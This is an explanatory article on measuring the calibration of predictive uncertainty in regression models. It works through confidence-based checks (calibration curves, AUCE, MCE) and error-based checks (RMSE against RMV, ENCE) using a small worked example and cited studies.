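# Checking the calibration of uncertainty in regression models: confidence-based and error-based measures

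## What it means for a regression model's uncertainty to be calibrated

A regression model predicts a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, the energy of a molecule or the position of an object in a camera image. Many regression models also output an uncertainty with each prediction, which indicates how far off the prediction is likely to be. Calibration is the agreement between these uncertainties and the model's actual errors. It matters whenever a decision depends on the uncertainty. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) mentions self-driving cars and the Kalman filter, a tracking algorithm that needs the variance of each position estimate to combine past and present measurements correctly.

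Researchers check calibration in two main ways. Confidence-based checks measure how often the true value falls inside the model's intervals, and summarise the result as the area under the calibration error curve (AUCE) and the maximum calibration error (MCE). Error-based checks compare the size of the errors with the predicted uncertainty, and summarise the result as the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE). The two kinds of check can give conflicting results for the same model because they use different definitions of calibration.

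### A single prediction

Suppose a model predicts a temperature of 20 °C for noon tomorrow, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The predicted value is the mean, μ, and the standard deviation is the predicted uncertainty, σ. If the model uses a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), μ and σ determine the probability that the temperature will fall in any given range. This distribution is called the predictive distribution.

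A predictive distribution gives a central interval for each confidence level, which is the range around μ that should contain the outcome with that probability. For a Gaussian, the interval runs from μ − kσ to μ + kσ, where k is about 0.67 for 50%, 1.00 for 68%, 1.64 for 90% and 1.96 for 95%. The 50% interval for noon tomorrow is therefore 18.7 to 21.3 °C, and the 90% interval is 16.7 to 23.3 °C.

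These values of k hold only for a Gaussian. Converting a variance into an interval requires knowing the distribution, and practitioners often assume it is Gaussian (*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, 2026). Testing the intervals then also tests that assumption. If the real errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, some intervals will have the wrong width even when σ is correct.

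Noon comes, and the thermometer shows 23 °C. The error, y − μ, is 3 °C. Dividing it by the predicted uncertainty gives the z-score:

z = (y − μ)/σ = 3/2 = 1.5

The z-score puts errors from confident and unconfident predictions on one scale. A central interval contains the outcome exactly when the absolute value of z is at most k. With z = 1.5, only the Gaussian intervals at levels above about 87% contain the 23 °C reading.

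We can't tell from a single error of 3 °C whether σ = 2 was the right uncertainty, because an error of that size would be unremarkable whether σ were 2 or 3. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, therefore treats calibration as measurable only over a whole data set.

### Where σ comes from

A standard neural network for regression outputs only μ, so modellers need another method to obtain σ. *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction* (Scalia, Grambow and colleagues, 2019) compares three. To build an ensemble, the modeller trains the same network several times from different random starting weights and takes the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. Bootstrapping works the same way, except that each network is trained on its own random sample of the training data, drawn with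 replacement. With MC-Dropout, the modeller trains a single network, runs it many times on the same input with a random selection of units switched off each time, and takes the spread of the outputs.

The spread between networks mainly captures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model does not know and which more representative data can reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data themselves, such as measurement error, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. To estimate the aleatoric part, the modeller gives the network a second output, for the variance of the noise. Adding the two parts gives the total:

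σ² = (average of the networks' own variances) + (variance of their means)

If five networks predict 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 °C, and each outputs a noise variance of 3.6, the variance of their predictions is 0.4. The total variance is then 3.6 + 0.4 = 4, so σ is 2 °C, as in the example above.

A network can learn to predict variance without noise labels for each example, because the training objective scores the whole predictive distribution. The usual objective is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the actual outcome. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the NLL of an outcome y is ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). A larger σ raises the first term and lowers the second, so for a group of predictions that share one σ, NLL is lowest when σ² equals their mean squared error.

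A common alternative is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the squared difference between the model's cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome, integrated over all possible values. CRPS has the same units as the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast has no spread.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the true distribution. Their scores depend on both the accuracy of μ and the quality of σ, so a model with small errors can score well even if its uncertainties are poor.

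Training on NLL does not guarantee a σ of the right size on new data. Levi and colleagues attribute overconfidence to networks that fit their training data very closely. Such a network makes small errors on that data and can lower its training NLL further by shrinking σ to match. On new data the errors are larger, but σ stays small. Underconfident and mixed cases also occur, depending on the training, so calibration has to be checked.

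### From classification to regression

In classification, the meaning of calibration is fairly settled. An event that a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 should occur about 80% of the time (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018, *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*). To test a rain forecaster, one collects the days with a forecast of 80% and counts how many were wet. Formally, P(Y = 1 | forecast = p) = p for every p, where Y = 1 means rain and the vertical bar means "among the cases where".

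This recipe fails when the outcome is continuous. The temperature is practically never exactly 20 °C, so there are no hits to count. The forecast is also a whole distribution instead of one probability, so each forecast may apply to very few cases, often just one.

The strongest definition in *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) is auto-calibration, which requires that among all cases with the same predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the rain test, and many other definitions are equivalent to it, but they differ for continuous outcomes. Resin and colleagues consider auto-calibration "very difficult, if not impossible, to check" in regression, and the definitions that are easy to check are weak.

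So a practical check has to test a weaker condition. Confidence-based checks test the whole distribution, at every confidence level, without grouping cases by their forecast. Error-based checks do group cases, by σ, but test only one feature of the distribution, the expected squared error.

### Three levels of calibration

The weakest requirement applies to the data set as a whole. Kuleshov and colleagues call a model calibrated if

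P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where F⁻¹(p) is the value below which the model's predictive distribution for that case places a probability of p. A tenth of all outcomes should fall below the model's 10% points, half below its medians, and so on. It follows that 90% intervals contain 90% of the outcomes. The probability runs over all inputs together, confident and unconfident predictions alike.

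By this definition, a model is miscalibrated whether its intervals cover too many outcomes or too few. A 50% interval that contains every outcome has a coverage of 100%, so the model is badly underconfident. Valdenegro-Toro is therefore mistaken in writing that a model with an enormous or infinite variance will always be calibrated because its intervals always cover the truth.

Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, uses a simpler condition at the same level, one that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution:

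average of z² over the data set ≈ 1

If σ has the right size, squared errors are on average as large as σ², and the ratio of the two, z², averages 1. This condition covers systematic error as well as scatter, since a model that always predicts too low also produces large values of z². Pernot therefore tests separately whether the average of z is near zero, which is desirable but not strictly part of calibration.

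Calibration on average is necessary but not sufficient, because errors in σ can cancel. Suppose σ is twice what it should be for half the predictions, which gives them an average z² of 0.25. If σ is about a quarter too small for the other half, their average z² is about 1.75. The average over the whole data set is then 1, even though every σ is wrong.

A stricter requirement applies among predictions with the same σ. Levi and colleagues define a well-calibrated model as one for which

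E[(y − μ)² | σ] = σ² for every value of σ,

where E stands for the expected value. When the model outputs σ = 1, the mean squared error should be 1, and when it outputs σ = 2, it should be 4. Dividing both sides by σ² gives the version in z-scores, E[z² | σ] = 1, which Pernot calls consistency. The cancelling errors of the previous paragraph would fail it if the two halves of the data had different values of σ. In a real data set exact values of σ may never repeat, so the analyst has to group predictions with similar σ, and some averaging returns within each group.

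The strictest requirement applies at each input:

E[z² | x] = 1 for every input x

Pernot calls this adaptivity and argues that it is what users mainly care about. A chemist wants a reliable uncertainty for the molecule being studied, not just uncertainties that are right on average across molecules with the same σ. The condition can't be tested directly on a finite data set, because that would take many outcomes for the same x. Analysts can only approximate the test by grouping inputs according to some feature.

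Pernot applied all three conditions to a neural network's predictions of atomization energy, the energy needed to break a molecule into separate atoms, for 13,885 molecules. The average of z² was 0.96 and the average of z was close to zero, so the model did well on the data set as a whole. Along the σ axis, the average of z² stayed near 1 for most molecules and rose above it only for the 980 with the largest uncertainties, possibly because the data there are sparse. When the molecules were sorted by mass, the uncertainties were probably too large for the lighter ones and slightly too small for the heavier ones, a pattern mostly invisible in the first two tests.

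In principle, the condition on z² at every complete input x is the strongest of the three. The input determines σ, so a model that meets the condition at every x also meets it for every σ, and therefore on average. The reverse does not hold. If x is reduced to one feature, such as mass, a model can pass the test by mass and fail the test by σ, or the other way round. None of the conditions on squared errors guarantees the right coverage at every confidence level, since distributions of different shapes can have the same variance.

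The confidence-based check measures coverage over the whole data set, while the error-based check uses squared errors among predictions with similar σ. Neither tests calibration at each input.

### Ten predictions

We can do both checks by hand on a small invented data set. The model outputs σ = 1 for five predictions and σ = 2 for the other five.

| Prediction | σ | Error (y − μ) | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
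| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 2 | −4.4 | −2.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

The squared z-scores add up to 20.3, so their average is 2.03, about twice what it should be. Overall, the errors are too large for the stated uncertainties by a factor of roughly 1.4 (the square root of 2.03). Luck could play a part because there are only ten predictions. A perfectly calibrated Gaussian model would produce an average this high in about one of every forty samples of that size. The average also doesn't show whether the problem is in the predictions at σ = 1, those at σ = 2, or both.

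## The confidence-based check: calibration curve, AUCE and maximum calibration error

The average of z² for the ten predictions measures only the overall size of the errors. The confidence-based check uses the same z-scores to test the model's intervals, from the narrowest to the widest.

Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*. The analyst chooses a series of confidence levels, such as 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. At each level, the analyst computes an interval for every prediction in the test set, then calculates the coverage, which is the fraction of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. Plotting coverage against confidence level gives the calibration curve, which follows the diagonal for a perfectly calibrated model, apart from sampling noise.

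If the predictive distributions are Gaussian, the z-scores are all the analyst needs. *Calibration and generalizability of probabilistic models on low-data chemical datasets with DIONYSUS* (2022) gives the coverage at level p as

C(p) = (number of predictions with |z| < k) / N, where k = Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2)

N is the number of predictions and Φ is the cumulative distribution of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The formula for k gives the multipliers from the previous section, such as 1.64 at the 90% level.

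Prediction 8 in the small data set has σ = 2 and an error of 3.4. Its 90% interval extends 3.3 on either side of the mean and misses the outcome. Its 95% interval extends 3.9 and contains it. Repeating the count for all ten predictions gives these values:

| Confidence level | k | Outcomes inside | Coverage | Coverage minus level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.10 |
| 68% | 1.00 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.18 |
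| 80% | 1.28 | 6 | 0.6 | −0.20 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 7 | 0.7 | −0.20 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 8 | 0.8 | −0.15 |

Coverage is too low at all five levels. This agrees with the average z² of 2.03.

### Reading the curve

With intervals centred on the mean, a curve below the diagonal means the model is overconfident, because its intervals miss more outcomes than they should, and a curve above the diagonal means it is underconfident. According to Nemani and colleagues, maintenance engineers often prefer a little underconfidence, since overconfident predictions of a machine's remaining life can lead to repairs that are needlessly early or too late. These engineers would want 90% intervals to contain very close to 90% of outcomes, or slightly more.

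The curve depends on the test data as well as the model. Nemani and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training points, to eight noisy points on a sine curve. They tested it on 100 points between −5 and 5, and the 90% intervals covered 95% of the outcomes. When they spread the 100 test points between −15 and 15, mostly far from the training data, the curve moved further from the diagonal and the same model looked more overconfident. They attribute this to errors that can keep growing with distance from the training data while the predicted uncertainty levels off.

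A calibration curve can also cross the diagonal. Suppose every σ equals the true standard deviation of the error, but the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The Gaussian 50% intervals then cover about 61% of the outcomes, the 90% intervals cover 90%, and the 99% intervals cover only 97.4%, so they miss more than twice as many outcomes as expected. The model is underconfident at low levels and overconfident at very high ones, even though σ is correct.

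In practice, a model may be miscalibrated mainly at one end of the curve. Scalia and colleagues plotted calibration curves for networks that predict the formation enthalpy of small organic molecules. When they used only the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble, coverage was about right below the 50% level and fell increasingly short above it. With bootstrapping, coverage stayed about right up to roughly the 75% level.

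### One-sided intervals and the probability integral transform

Kuleshov and colleagues define calibration as P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p. This definition uses one-sided intervals, so the 90% interval contains every value up to the predicted 90th percentile. The calibration curve then plots the fraction of outcomes with y ≤ F⁻¹(p) against p.

For a continuous distribution, y ≤ F⁻¹(p) is the same condition as F(y) ≤ p. The quantity

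u = F(y)

is the probability integral transform (PIT) of the outcome, meaning the probability that the model gave to values no higher than the one that occurred. If the outcome lands on the model's median, u is 0.5. A forecast system is probabilistically calibrated when its u values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a definition that *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, traces to Dawid in 1984. The one-sided calibration curve is simply the cumulative distribution of the u values, so checking it against the diagonal and checking the u values for uniformity are the same test.

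Forecasters usually plot the u values as a histogram. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) explains that a U-shape indicates intervals that are too narrow on average, because too many outcomes land in the tails, while a hump in the middle indicates distributions that are too wide. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that biased predictions usually produce a triangular histogram. For instance, a model that tends to predict too low has too many u values near 1.

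For the ten predictions, u = Φ(z), so the sign of the error now matters. In increasing order, the values, rounded to two decimals, are 0.01, 0.10, 0.27, 0.38, 0.54, 0.66, 0.79, 0.86, 0.96 and 1.00. Two of them lie below the 10% level, where one is expected, so the one-sided coverage there is 0.2. At the 90% level it is 0.8.

An overconfident model has too many outcomes in both tails, so its one-sided curve lies above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high levels. Nemani and colleagues state that coverage above the confidence level means underconfidence, without distinguishing between one-sided and symmetric intervals. This rule works for symmetric intervals, but at the 10% level of the one-sided curve it would make the ten-prediction model look underconfident.

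The one-sided version is the stricter test, because a symmetric interval ignores the direction of an error. If a model always predicts too low, but its absolute errors are distributed like those of a zero-mean Gaussian with the stated σ, its symmetric intervals have perfect coverage at every level and the symmetric curve lies on the diagonal. But no outcome falls below the model's median, so the one-sided coverage at the 50% level is 0 instead of 0.5. Correct one-sided coverage at every level, however, guarantees correct coverage for symmetric intervals too.

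### AUCE and MCE

To compare models, researchers reduce the curve to a number. The area under the calibration error curve is the gap between the curve and the diagonal, ignoring its sign, averaged over all confidence levels:

AUCE = ∫₀¹ |C(p) − p| dp

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap at any level:

MCE = max |C(p) − p| over all p between 0 and 1

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019) introduced the name AUCE in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*. Their networks estimated the distance to the object in each pixel of a street scene, given a camera image and sparse laser measurements. An existing score measured how well the uncertainties ranked the pixels from least to most reliable, but a model could get a perfect score while consistently understating its uncertainty. They added AUCE to check the size of the uncertainties. They built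 the symmetric interval μ ± kσ for every pixel at 100 confidence levels, computed the coverage at each level, and took the area under the curve of absolute gaps between coverage and confidence level.

All the networks were trained on computer-generated scenes and tested on real ones. AUCE improved with more ensemble members but got worse with more MC-Dropout passes per image. For both methods, the intervals came from a single Gaussian that approximated a mixture of several, so AUCE also reflected any error in that approximation.

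Gustafsson and colleagues describe AUCE as a natural generalisation of the expected calibration error (ECE) used in classification, though the two are only partly alike. ECE is computed by grouping predictions by their stated confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy inside each group, whereas AUCE uses all the predictions at every confidence level, without grouping them.

A simple case gives a feeling for the scale of the two measures. Suppose the errors are Gaussian with mean zero, and every stated σ is c times the true standard deviation. The area can then be worked out exactly:

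AUCE = |½ − (2/π) arctan c|

| Stated σ relative to the true value | Coverage of 90% intervals | AUCE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 59% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 times | 81% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Equal | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 times | 96% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Twice | 99.9% | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Even an AUCE of 0.07 corresponds here to uncertainties that are wrong by a fifth or a quarter. A σ of half the true value gets the same scores as a σ of twice the true value, so neither measure distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. To tell them apart, an analyst needs the curve or the signed area. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) recommends looking at the sign for this reason. The weakness of the signed area is that the parts above and below the diagonal cancel when the curve crosses it.

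For the ten predictions, the exact integral gives an AUCE of 0.11. Averaging the gaps in the five-row table gives 0.17, because four of its five levels lie above 60%, where the gaps are larger. The largest gap in that table is 0.20, but the gap reaches 0.23 just below the 73% level. Using evenly and fairly closely spaced levels avoids most of these discrepancies.

### When AUCE and MCE disagree

AUCE and MCE can rank two models differently. In the following invented example, model A has a small gap at every level, while model B is perfectly calibrated up to the 70% level and then falls well short.

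| Confidence level | Coverage, model A | Coverage, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| **Average gap (AUCE)** | **0.06** | **0.03** |
| **Largest gap (MCE)** | **0.06** | **0.16** |

Model B has the lower AUCE but model A has the lower MCE, so the better choice depends on which intervals the user needs. If an engineer sets a safety margin with 90% intervals, the true value will fall outside them 26% of the time with model B and 16% of the time with model A. Model B is better for someone who uses only the 50% intervals. Scalia and colleagues recommend MCE for high-risk applications because it measures the worst case, although the user may not need intervals at the confidence level where the worst case occurs.

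Their results for molecules showed the same kind of disagreement. For ensembling and bootstrapping, adding aleatoric to epistemic uncertainty made AUCE slightly worse but improved MCE.

The two measures often agree, in which case MCE adds little to AUCE. Cui, Hu and Zhu (2020), in *Calibrated Reliable Regression using Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, computed the average and maximum gap for eight methods of forecasting bike-sharing demand an hour ahead. MC-Dropout had an average gap of 0.258 and a maximum of 0.432, compared with 0.038 and 0.066 for an ensemble. Both measures ranked the eight methods in the same order, apart from one tie. For seven of them, the maximum was between 1.5 and 1.8 times the average, roughly the ratio expected if every σ were wrong by the same factor.

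### Related scores and their names

Several other scores summarise the same curve. Kuleshov and colleagues proposed a weighted sum of squared gaps, computed from one-sided intervals:

calibration error = Σ wⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²

Here p̂ⱼ is the observed coverage at level pⱼ and wⱼ is a weight. Squaring gives large gaps more influence. They set every weight to 1 in their experiments but suggested weights proportional to the number of outcomes inside each interval as an alternative. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) presents the proportional weights as their recommendation. Because the score is a sum, doubling the number of equally weighted levels roughly doubles it. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) uses the square root of the sum, which puts the score back on the scale of a probability.

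In chemistry and materials science, the area between the curve and the diagonal is usually called the miscalibration area. *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) credits the underlying comparison to *Methods for comparing uncertainty quantifications for material property predictions* (Tran, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2019). The miscalibration area equals AUCE when the intervals are symmetric and the sign of the gap between the curve and the diagonal is ignored.

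Cui and colleagues call the average gap the expectation of coverage probability error (ECPE) and the largest gap the maximum value of coverage probability error (MCPE). ECPE approximates the miscalibration area when the levels are closely and evenly spaced. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) gives the range of ECPE as 0 to 1, whereas Hirschfeld and colleagues put the worst possible miscalibration area at 0.5. Both can be right, because ECPE can be near 1 if the analyst tests only a level such as 99% and finds no coverage, but an average over the whole range of levels can't exceed 0.5.

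The same name can also refer to different calculations. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* defines ECPE with prediction intervals at each level, while *A Deterministic Approximation to Neural SDEs* (2020) uses one-sided coverage at 11 levels. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024), in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, use 100 one-sided levels and call the result the probabilistic calibration error. *Uncertainty Toolbox* (2021), a software library paper, reports an ECE for regression over 99 levels. Nemani and colleagues also use the name ECE, with either equal weights or weights proportional to the number of outcomes inside the interval.

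These choices make a considerable difference. The following scores all describe the ten predictions, at the nine levels from 10% to 90%:

| Score | Symmetric intervals | One-sided intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Average gap, weighted by outcomes inside | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Largest gap | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sum of squared gaps | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Square root of that sum | 0.41 | 0.24 |

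The columns differ because a symmetric interval has a surplus or shortfall in coverage on both sides, while a one-sided interval has it on only one. When errors are equally likely in either direction, the one-sided area is exactly half the symmetric area. A reader who compares a one-sided score from one paper with a symmetric score from another could therefore conclude that the first model is twice as well calibrated when the two are equally good.

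Weights can cause larger discrepancies. The general formula for MCE in Scalia and colleagues, carried over from classification, multiplies each gap by the fraction of predictions in its bin. For confidence-based calibration, they set this weight to 1/K for K levels. If the formula is taken literally, a largest gap of 0.20 would become 0.002 at 100 levels. Some papers may also express gaps in percentage points, which multiplies an average gap by 100 and a squared one by 10,000. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the type of interval, levels, weights and units match.

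### Strengths and limits of pooling

Every point on the calibration curve uses every prediction in the test set, which Scalia and colleagues count as the method's main advantage. With a test set of 1,000 molecules, the coverage values at the 50% and 90% levels both use all 1,000 predictions. The analyst also doesn't have to decide how to divide the predictions into groups.

The check also tests the shape of the predictive distribution, which is an advantage for anyone who uses the intervals. In the Laplace example, σ is right but the 99% intervals are wrong, and the curve reveals the problem. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* treats this sensitivity to shape as a drawback, because many users take uncertainty to mean the variance alone, and a skewed or heavy-tailed distribution can produce a large area even when the variance is right. It therefore recommends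 methods that compare errors with σ more directly. The objection is sound for someone who needs only σ.

Sensitivity to shape also makes a poor curve harder to diagnose. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) applied the check to test cases with known faults. The curve left the diagonal when the uncertainties were wrong on average, when they were wrong only among predictions with similar σ, and when they were right but the assumed distribution was not. The curve contained more information than the average of z², but it didn't identify the fault by itself.

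The most serious limit comes from pooling the predictions. The symmetric curve depends only on the collection of absolute z-scores, so shuffling the z-scores among the predictions doesn't change it. In the ten-prediction data set, the 90% intervals miss three outcomes, so coverage is 0.7 whether those misses belong to predictions with σ = 1 or σ = 2.

Errors in σ can also cancel, as they can in the average of z². Hirschfeld and colleagues point out that a method can be overconfident about half the points, underconfident about the other half, and still have a miscalibration area of 0. Exact cancellation at every level would be unusual, but partial cancellation is easy to produce. For example, if the errors are Gaussian and σ is half its true value for half the predictions and twice its true value for the rest, each half has an AUCE of 0.20 and an MCE of 0.32. Together, they have an AUCE of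 about 0.05 and an MCE of 0.11. That AUCE is lower than that of a model whose σ is uniformly 20% too small. Recalibration based on the pooled curve can bring that curve close to the diagonal even when σ is unrelated to the errors.

Finding which predictions cause the miscalibration requires another kind of plot. *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, a comparison of uncertainty metrics on chemical data, describes a model whose miscalibration area came mostly from an excess of small errors. The area and the pooled z-scores showed that the uncertainties were too large overall. The researchers had to plot error size against predicted uncertainty to trace the excess to the predictions with the highest σ, whose errors were much smaller than σ implied.

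## The error-based check: stated uncertainty against observed error, and ENCE

In the chemical data, plotting error size against predicted uncertainty showed which predictions were at fault. The error-based check makes this comparison systematic by grouping predictions with similar σ.

Levi and colleagues proposed the check in 2019 and published it in a journal in 2022. It tests their definition of a well-calibrated model:

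E[(μ − y)² | σ²] = σ² for every value of σ²

They condition on σ because the pooled calibration curve can look right even when σ has nothing to do with the errors.

### Why the squared error should match the variance

Walker, Reith-Braun and Hanebeck, in *Weaknesses of the ANEES and New Calibration Measures for Multivariate Predictions*, derive the comparison from the law of total variance. The variance of the errors over a data set has two parts: the average of the error variances at each input, and the variance of the mean errors across inputs. If the predictions are unbiased at every input, all the mean errors are zero and only the first part remains. If σ² is also the true error variance at each input, then

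mean squared error = mean of σ²

This holds on average for the whole data set and for any group of predictions selected by σ. Splitting the data by σ makes it harder for overconfident and underconfident predictions to cancel out.

Levi's definition does not require unbiased predictions, so a large σ can make up for a bias. In an example from Walker and colleagues, the outcome has a variance of 1 and the predicted mean is off by 3. The expected squared error is 1 + 9 = 10, so a model that states a variance of 10 satisfies the definition, although its mean is wrong and its variance is ten times that of the outcome.

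Küppers, Schneider and Haselhoff (2022), in *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection*, call this condition "variance calibration". They point out that it guarantees correct coverage if the predictions are unbiased and the outcomes are normally distributed around them, since a Gaussian's mean and variance determine all its intervals. This requires the errors to be Gaussian within each group of equal σ, because a group that mixes narrow and wide Gaussians can have the right variance but tails heavier than a Gaussian's.

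### From sorted predictions to ENCE

Even if σ is exactly right, individual errors vary a great deal in size, as *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) notes for weather forecasts. With a Gaussian and σ = 2, a quarter of the errors are smaller than 0.64 and one in twenty is larger than 3.9. The check therefore needs an average over many errors, which Levi and colleagues obtain with bins:

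1. Sort the predictions by σ.
2. Cut the sorted list into N bins with the same number of predictions in each.
3. In each bin, compute the root mean variance, RMV = √(mean of σ²), and the root mean squared error, RMSE = √(mean of (y − μ)²).
4. Plot RMSE against RMV, with one point for each bin.
5. Divide the gap between RMV and RMSE in each bin by RMV, and average the results.

The last step gives the expected normalized calibration error:

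ENCE = (1/N) Σ |RMV(j) − RMSE(j)| / RMV(j)

A perfect score is 0. An ENCE of 0.2, or 20%, means that a bin's typical error differs from its typical σ by 20% of that σ, on average across the bins.

RMV averages the variances before taking the square root because averaging σ directly would make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have σ = 1 and half have σ = 3. If both values are right, the mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and the RMSE is 2.24. RMV is also 2.24, but the average σ is 2.

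Doubling every error and every σ leaves ENCE unchanged, so a very inaccurate model can score 0 if its σ values correctly reflect the size of its errors. Levi and colleagues intended this separation of calibration from accuracy. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* lists ENCE among the metrics that measure accuracy as well as uncertainty, since the formula contains the RMSE, but this classification is misleading.

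### Ten predictions in two bins

The ten predictions from the earlier example fall naturally into two bins of five.

| Bin | Mean squared error | RMSE | RMV | Gap divided by RMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 |
| σ = 2 | 13.11 | 3.62 | 2 | 0.81 |

ENCE is the average of the last column, 0.46. Nearly all of it comes from the predictions with σ = 2, whose errors are 1.8 times as large as stated. The errors at σ = 1 are slightly smaller than stated, which is unremarkable for five predictions. The σ = 2 bin also has only five predictions, but a calibrated Gaussian model would produce an RMSE that high in only about one of every 170 such samples. The calibration curve showed that the 90% intervals missed too many outcomes, but it could not show that all three misses were at σ = 2.

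The separate bins show where the uncertainties are miscalibrated, but averaging them into ENCE removes that information. Suppose the two groups exchanged z-scores, so that the predictions with σ = 1 had the large ones. The RMSE would then be 1.81 at σ = 1 and 1.77 at σ = 2, and the normalized gaps would be 0.81 and 0.12. ENCE would still be 0.46 and the symmetric calibration curve wouldn't change, so only the plot would distinguish the two models.

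### Reading the plot

With RMSE on the vertical axis, a point above the diagonal means the errors in that bin are larger than the stated uncertainty, so the model is overconfident there, while a point below the diagonal means it is underconfident. The directions are reversed on the symmetric calibration curve, where overconfidence appears below the diagonal.

If all the points lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 1.2, every σ is too small by the same factor, and multiplying them all by 1.2 corrects them. Levi and colleagues found roughly this pattern for an object detector, whose points rose steadily and lay entirely above the diagonal.

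A flat line is a more serious fault, because the size of the errors doesn't depend on σ. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) shows such a line for one of two simulated data sets, while the points for the other follow the diagonal closely. If a flat line crosses the diagonal, the model is overconfident at values of σ below the crossing and underconfident above it. Multiplying every σ by a constant can't correct this.

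### The same comparison in weather forecasting

Meteorologists compared stated uncertainty with error long before ENCE. A weather centre runs an ensemble of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or physics, and takes the standard deviation of the results, called the spread, as the uncertainty. Leutbecher's 2009 seminar paper, *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, credits the comparison of spread with error to Talagrand and colleagues (1997).

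The basic version averages both quantities over a region and a set of forecasts. Leutbecher also describes averaging them separately for different levels of ensemble variance, which is essentially the check that Levi and colleagues later proposed for machine learning. *Improving medium-range ensemble weather forecasts with hierarchical ensemble transformers* (2023) uses the same plot, with spread on the horizontal axis, RMSE on the vertical axis and a dashed diagonal. It adds a histogram of the number of cases at each level of spread, so readers can see which points are based on few cases.

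Forecasters often report only a global ratio of spread to error. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning weather model, associates a ratio below 1 with too little spread when bias is small. *Xaurora* (2026) notes that a global ratio of 1 does not guarantee that the spread follows the error locally, so it also bins the grid points by spread.

The meteorological work includes a correction for ensemble size that matters for small ensembles of neural networks. Suppose the M members and the true value are all independent draws from one distribution with variance σ². Leutbecher shows that the squared error of the ensemble mean then averages (1 + 1/M)σ², because the mean of a few members is itself imprecise. The uncorrected variance of the members averages only (1 − 1/M)σ². With five members, these are 1.2σ² and 0.8σ², so the RMSE is about 22% larger than the spread even though the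 ensemble is perfect. With 50 members, the difference is 2%.

Equal spread and error is also weaker evidence of reliability than many forecasters assume. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, prove that an unreliable ensemble can have equal spread and error even after any average bias is removed. This can happen when the members vary too much or too little over the long run, but a mismatch between how well they predict each other and how well they predict the truth offsets this. Dirkson and Buehner warn that tuning an ensemble until its spread equals its error can make its forecasts worse.

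### What dividing by RMV does

Levi and colleagues divide each gap by RMV because they expect larger errors where σ is larger. Without the division, the bins with the largest σ would dominate the average. The division also removes the units, so ENCE is the same whether temperatures are in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

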